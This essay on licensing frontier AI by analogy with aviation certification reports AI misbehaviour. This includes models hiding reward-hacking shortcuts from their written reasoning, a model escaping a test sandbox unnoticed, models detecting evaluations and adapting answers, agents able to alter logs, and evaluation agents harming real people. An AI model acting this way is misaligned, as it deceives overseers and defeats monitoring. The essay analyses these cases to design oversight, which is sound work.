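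*Certified Safe* turns the idea into a procedure based mainly on the FAA's type certificate. The procedure would apply to any model that a developer planned to train using compute above a high threshold.

| Stage | What would happen | Closest step in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects at each point. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures and grants a Training Authorization. | None, since a manufacturer can start designing without permission |
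| During training | The regulator monitors progress and lists the requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. | Settling which standards apply and how to show compliance |
| After training | The developer runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies the results. | Ground and flight tests |
| Approval | The regulator issues a deployment card that sets the legal conditions of use. | Type certificate |
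| After release | The developer follows instructions for continued safety. | Maintenance instructions and airworthiness directives |

The first stage is stricter than anything the FAA requires of manufacturers. This is justified because someone could steal a partly trained model, or the developer could start using it internally, whereas an unfinished airliner can't carry passengers. If the model's abilities grew faster than the developer had forecast, the regulator would have an early sign that neither it nor the developer understood the training well enough.

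The second stage would be much harder than in aviation. An AI regulator would have no equivalent of Part 25 to start from, so it would have to write almost all the requirements for each model until it had built up a general code. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments for showing that a model meets each one. Its most urgent recommendations are therefore to improve evaluations, begin defining when a model is ready for release, and find better ways to detect large training runs.

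*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new international organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's government oversaw AI developers to an agreed standard, and would leave that government to regulate individual companies and models. Participating countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialized chips to those jurisdictions. The proposal partly follows ICAO's example, though the trade penalty is more like the FAA's restrictions on airlines from countries with poor oversight.

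This would give governments a reason to regulate their own developers without requiring foreign inspectors in every laboratory. But a customs officer could not tell whether a manufacturer had used an uncertified model to design a pump or answer its customers. The chip controls would be easier to enforce than the import ban. The system would also need the United States and China to join, because each has a large enough market to make exclusion costly for everyone else.

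Governments have adopted these ideas unevenly. OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a later political shift away from such rules and an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. State laws reflect that consensus. The MONITOR Act brings licensing back, and the draft SAFE AI Act would cover internal use, which *Certified Safe* had identified as a way to evade approval. The draft would also let the regulator require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Anderljung and colleagues had listed a similar possible standard in 2023, avoiding large jumps in ability between models. No organization certifies jurisdictions for AI. The closest existing measures are American chip export controls, which depend on who the buyer is, not on how well its government supervises AI.

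### The arguments against licensing

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI if governments copied it unchanged. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed substance, an AI product is hard to define when its developer keeps updating the model and other companies adapt it and connect it to their own software. A drug trial can measure the rate of a known side effect, but for some AI risks nobody knows the probabilities or even all the possible harms. The harm may also spread far beyond the user who chose to take the risk.

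An AI regulator could partly solve the first problem by deciding which updates need a new review, as the FAA does with changes to an approved design, but it would have to decide far more often. The second problem is harder because a regulator can test a model only for the dangers it has thought of. Approval would therefore mean that the model passed those tests, not that it was safe. Approval could still be worthwhile if the tests covered the worst known dangers. Carpenter and Ezell expect better evaluations and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to ease some of these difficulties.

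Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that people with bad intentions won't apply for a license, and that governments cannot keep powerful models out of the wrong hands for long because training will keep getting cheaper. They would rather protect the targets of misuse, such as computer systems. They also worry that licensing would leave society dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. A twin-engine airliner has the same problem when one mistake can stop both engines. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends the argument and favors resilience over attempts to stop AI from spreading.

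In 2026, Zhipu reportedly needed only about five months to match Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, which supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. But their preferred defenses take time to build, and delaying the first release of a dangerous ability provides some of that time. Licensing only the few most capable models would also leave people free to build and use thousands of others, which reduces the danger of relying on the same few.

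Another concern is that licensing would protect large companies from competition. If approval cost $20 million per model, it would add about 4 percent to the cost of a $520 million training run but more than double the cost of a $15 million one. Suspicion is reasonable when large companies support such rules, and several contributors to Anderljung and colleagues' paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as the state laws do with their $500 million revenue limit. An exemption works as long as only rich companies can build dangerous models. As training gets cheaper, a regulator will have to extend the rules to smaller companies or leave some dangerous models outside them. If it extends the rules, it could reduce the burden on small developers by paying for their tests.

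Large companies can also gain from weak regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that in November 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and others, who disagree about much else, accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". A law that overrides stricter state laws and rarely lets the government block a model could suit an established developer at least as well as an expensive license.

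Perhaps the most serious practical objection is that regulators know too little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would control releases, using assessments by private organizations. It notes that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If models needed approval before release, a staff shortage would delay them, and companies would press the regulator to approve them with less scrutiny.

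Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI and that a competitive market of independent private verifiers would do better. Verifiers could probably pay more than the government and hire faster. But they would have to start from scratch, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. Fifty evaluators for each developer would be 250 people, more than five times the staff of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification work, but still a small federal agency.

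Competition between verifiers could also weaken their judgment if developers choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft bill would bar payment that depends on the results, but a developer could still hire a more lenient verifier the next year. Boeing's representatives faced similar pressure because their employer was also the applicant. If Congress prefers private verifiers, the regulator could collect a fee from each developer and assign the verifier itself.

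## What an AI approval rule could require

A regulator that can refuse to approve an AI model still has to decide what to require of its developer. It could require a specific design, as Congress did with TCAS II. It could standardize a shared interface, such as the messages TCAS units exchange. Or it could limit a model's use until the model has a track record, as the FAA did with ETOPS.

### Requiring a design: readable reasoning

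The closest equivalent to TCAS II in AI would be a rule that models must reason in text people can read. Many models already write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this text gives developers a rare chance to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. A monitoring program can read the text and block the action or call a person.

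The argument depends on the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes information through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. To carry a result from the last layer back to the first, it has to write a token and read it again. If the model has *L* layers and writes *n* tokens of reasoning, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before is roughly

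$$L \text{ without written reasoning}, \qquad nL \text{ with it}$$

A model with 100 layers can therefore take about 100 such steps without writing anything, but 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens, so for a hard enough task it has to write something down. Models also learn from human writing, so by default they use words in much the usual way. On easier tasks a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but Korbak and colleagues considered that less dependable.

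They also expected the advantage to be fragile. Developers could train models in ways that make the text less readable, or switch to an architecture that passes numbers instead of words back to the first layer. A developer might do this to save money even if every developer would be better off keeping the text readable.

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, considers voluntary agreements, domestic policy and treaties as possible solutions to that problem. A forum post by one of the co-authors, *on keeping chains of thought monitorable*, describes the domestic option, in which a government could require readable reasoning in every sufficiently advanced model or refuse to buy models without it. The paper itself makes milder recommendations. It recommends that developers publish tests of how easy their models are to monitor, and that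 governments prepare ways of verifying compliance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also favors publishing such tests as a voluntary norm.

Whether a legal requirement for readable reasoning could hold depends on how much efficiency developers would lose by complying. The co-author asked a small, informal sample of people in technical AI safety how much more efficient a model without readable reasoning might be by the time AI matches people at most tasks. The median answer was ten times, but the answers varied enormously. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a tenfold loss would set a law-abiding developer back about 15 months. The co-author guessed that coordination would fail if the loss were more than about threefold, or seven months. A temporary rule could also backfire, because developers would gain the whole tenfold improvement at once when it ended.

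### When the text stops matching the behavior

A more basic objection is that a model can write harmless-looking text while something else drives its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), describes how training can cause this. During a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

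If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew by the same 26 percent, it would have left 11 of 100 unmentioned at first and 46 of 126 at the end. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run with the penalty was a single small one, and Google did not use it for any model it released. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

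A badly designed law could create the same pressure. If a regulator refused to approve models whose reasoning contained alarming statements, developers would have a reason to train their models not to make such statements.

The technical basis for the requirement is also weakening. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before could manage only six-minute problems.

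Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was still hard over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only with such instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use. Nine months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented the lack of this ability as reassuring. But a later OpenAI paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), found that better basic training and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent.

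This is a poor basis for a law that names one design. TCAS II has stayed useful for decades, but readable reasoning might lose much of its value in a few years. A strict requirement could also rule out something better. Korbak and colleagues thought some kinds of direct training on a model's reasoning might improve its behavior considerably, and they warned against preserving readable reasoning unconditionally.

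A performance standard would stay useful longer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a capable model score the text for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These scores take little compute, but a developer could train a model to write explanations that are clear and complete but false. A more convincing test would set up situations in which a model misbehaves and count how often the developer's monitors catch it. A regulator could require a minimum detection rate and let developers reach it by reading the model's text, watching its actions or inspecting its internal calculations.

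According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a developer that relied mainly on a model's written reasoning to show it was safe would have to keep that reasoning readable and prove that the model could not cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. The jump from six-minute to 40-minute problems makes the second requirement harder to meet.

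One narrow design rule may still be worth having for now. A regulator could forbid developers to reward or penalize a model's reasoning text without permission, and could check their training records. This would prevent the mistake Google described, with little burden. The rule could expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it.

### Fixing an interface: reports, logs and access

A shared interface constrains developers less than a required design, as ACAS X showed. An AI regulator could leave a model's design to its developer and standardize the information outsiders receive. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterward. Each requires particular information from the developer.

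Incident reports are the easiest to standardize. Several states already require them, with different deadlines. A common form could record which version of the model was involved, what access it had, what it did, and how long people took to notice and stop it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI incident in which the company's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then took another two and a half hours to stop the agent, so most of the delay came after detection. If a regulator had the same three times for a hundred incidents, it could tell whether developers generally needed better alarms or faster decisions.

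Investigators also need logs, the records of what a model wrote and did. Rein, who works at the evaluation organization METR, notes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs, which made their actions much easier to notice. But an agent that can alter the logs can remove that evidence. Rein therefore argues that developers should protect recording systems as carefully as any other security-critical equipment. A rule could require developers to keep logs where the agent cannot change them and to preserve them for a fixed period.

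Logs of actions have an advantage over logs of reasoning, because an agent with any architecture still has to send commands to other computers. But action logs alone are not enough. AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment, while a monitoring program watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, according to 凤凰网. Earlier models had managed less than 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

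Reasoning text has the opposite weakness. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the text is the main clue to bad behavior. A developer should therefore record both.

Complete logs would contain a lot of private information about users, so a rule would have to limit who reads them. Utah's agreement with a medical company, discussed below, lets the company give data to state-vetted auditors, but only after the company removes patients' identities from individual records.

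Outside evaluators need access to the model itself, including a version without safeguards, early enough for their results to affect the release. They also need up-to-date tests. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning unusually well, but nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it did not exist yet. A regulator should therefore be able to call back an older model for retesting.

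Evaluators can cause harm too. In 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI responded by pausing its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightening its internet access controls, monitoring tests in real time and reconsidering how it designed them. A law that gives evaluators access to a dangerous model should require them to follow security rules too.

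A standard form will not reveal a fact that a developer wants to hide. Boeing's employees knew about MCAS long before the FAA understood it. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger federal protection for whistleblowers in the AI industry, which would give a regulator a second source of information.

### Limiting use until a model earns a record

A regulator that cannot judge a model in advance can approve it for a small job and expand the job as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this in medicine. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue first-time acne prescriptions, from a short list of treatments for the skin, without a visit to a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physician review has three stages:

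| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterward |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company as having state authorization. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) suspends certain rules for 12 months but states that this is not an endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI. Under the agreement, the company may offer only the services in its proposal and cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm the AI causes.

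ETOPS also expanded in stages, but the FAA kept counting engine shutdowns as the limits grew. In Utah the AI's task stays the same and the checking decreases. Each stage therefore produces weaker evidence than the one before. Suppose one prescription in 200 were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week. The chance of finding an error in any given week would be

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

so the physician would need about ten weeks, on average, to see the first one.

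If the AI makes a serious error with probability *p*, the chance of no serious errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 100 patients without a serious error, the physician can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3 percent. After 500, the figure is 0.6 percent. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the pilot would need about 30,000 patients. Utah's numbers are reasonable for an acne cream, where most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop using it, but they would be far too small for a drug that could kill.

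The same reasoning works for hours. If failures happen at a rate *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For the 180-minute ETOPS limit of 2 failures in 100,000 hours, this gives the 150,000 engine hours that Boeing could not have collected before the 777 entered service. If a single failure occurs, many more hours are required.

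| Failures seen | Hours needed to show a rate below 2 in 100,000 (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 237,000 |
| 2 | 315,000 |
| 3 | 388,000 |

An AI developer can accumulate operating hours much faster than an airline. Running around the clock, 200 copies of a model would reach 150,000 hours in a month, and 10,000 copies would reach that total in 15 hours. But it is difficult to know what to conclude from those hours.

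For one thing, someone has to notice the failures. A stopped engine is obvious, but a model can cut a corner without anyone realizing. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of failures, a clean record shows less, and the required time becomes

$$T \approx \frac{3}{d\lambda}$$

At the end of Google's training run, the model mentioned about 64 percent of its shortcuts. A reviewer who found only those would need 235,000 hours without seeing a failure instead of 150,000.

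The formula also assumes that failures occur at random, but an attacker searches for a request that makes the model fail and then repeats it. Millions of ordinary conversations reveal little about how long that search would take, so a regulator assessing misuse would learn more by paying skilled people to attack the model.

### Models that change or suspect a test

Under ETOPS, an aircraft with a different engine needed its own approval. AI developers often update their models, and an update can change behavior unrelated to the update's purpose. If it takes a month to build a model's record and the developer replaces the model every month, the completed record always covers the previous model.

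Requiring every update to restart from zero would discourage developers from fixing faults, the same problem that grandfathering avoids in aviation. A regulator could instead give partial credit for the old version's record. If it counted half of an old version's 150,000 clean hours, the new version would need 75,000 of its own. There is no formula for choosing the fraction, but it should probably be high for a small correction and close to zero for a newly trained model. The FAA's early approval of the 777 suggests that a developer could also earn credit by showing that the new version avoids every fault that caused trouble in earlier ones.

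Utah's agreement has a simple form of change control. Nolla Health must follow the safety protocol in its proposal, and all the parties must sign a written approval for any amendment to that protocol. If a protocol names the exact version of the model, this requirement also prevents a company from replacing the model without the state's knowledge.

A harder problem is that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. An engine on a test stand runs the same way whoever is watching. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also finds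 that its newer models can often recognize a test and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

A test result can be valid even if the model suspects it is being tested. The model might behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test, and one that raises the possibility in almost every test may raise it in ordinary use too. But if behavior does differ between tests and real use, more testing won't help. If the model can tell the two apart, 150,000 hours of testing without a failure would show a regulator that failures are rare in tests, but would put no upper limit on the failure rate in real use.

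Evidence from actual use avoids part of the problem of models recognizing tests, which is an argument for staged approval. Random checks are especially useful because the AI cannot tell which prescriptions a physician will sample. A developer could also make its tests more realistic by building them from real tasks, with users' permission, or by replaying a model's past work with small changes. Some doubt would remain, since 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether someone is monitoring them. If a model often recognizes tests, a regulator should therefore treat its clean test record as weaker evidence and expand its use more slowly.

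### Machine learning in certified aircraft

Aviation regulators face a smaller version of the same difficulty because manufacturers want to put machine learning in aircraft. The usual standard for airborne software, RTCA's DO-178C, requires more evidence when a failure would do more harm. For the most critical software, the developer must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and show that tests exercise every decision in that code.

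This works poorly for a neural network. The code of a network is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers, so a handful of tests can exercise all of it, and a network with random weights could pass the same coverage tests as a good one. The weights determine the network's behavior, and no particular weight corresponds to a particular requirement.

Engineers can inspect the collision-avoidance system ACAS X entry by entry, because it looks up its advisories in a precomputed table. But in the version for uncrewed aircraft, the table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for aircraft electronics. In 2016 Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate such a table and cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000. The network only approximates the table, though, so it could give bad advice in a situation nobody tested.

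In 2017 Guy Katz and other researchers at Stanford tried to rule this out by proof, using a program called Reluplex. They studied 45 prototype networks for uncrewed aircraft, each with 300 simple units that can be on or off. A network therefore has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of unit states, far too many to check individually. Reluplex eliminates large groups of them at once. The researchers proved, for example, that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. For another property they found a counterexample, which random testing might easily have missed.

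Such a proof is much stronger than a clean record because it covers every situation in the stated range. But it requires someone to state the property exactly. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be written as limits on a few angles and speeds, but nobody can write "does not help anyone build a weapon" as limits on numbers. The networks were also tiny compared with a frontier AI model, yet some of the proofs took many hours.

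Regulators have moved cautiously. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favors starting with lower-risk uses and separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. EASA published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 it opened its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI to public comment until February 2026. At the end of 2025 neither agency had a binding general standard for approving machine learning in aircraft.

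Both agencies have found it easiest to start with a model whose weights stay fixed after approval. The manufacturer can then test the same model that will fly, and the regulator can treat any retraining as a design change. A developer of general-purpose AI could accept that condition for a version it sells to hospitals or banks, and keep updating the version it offers everyone else.
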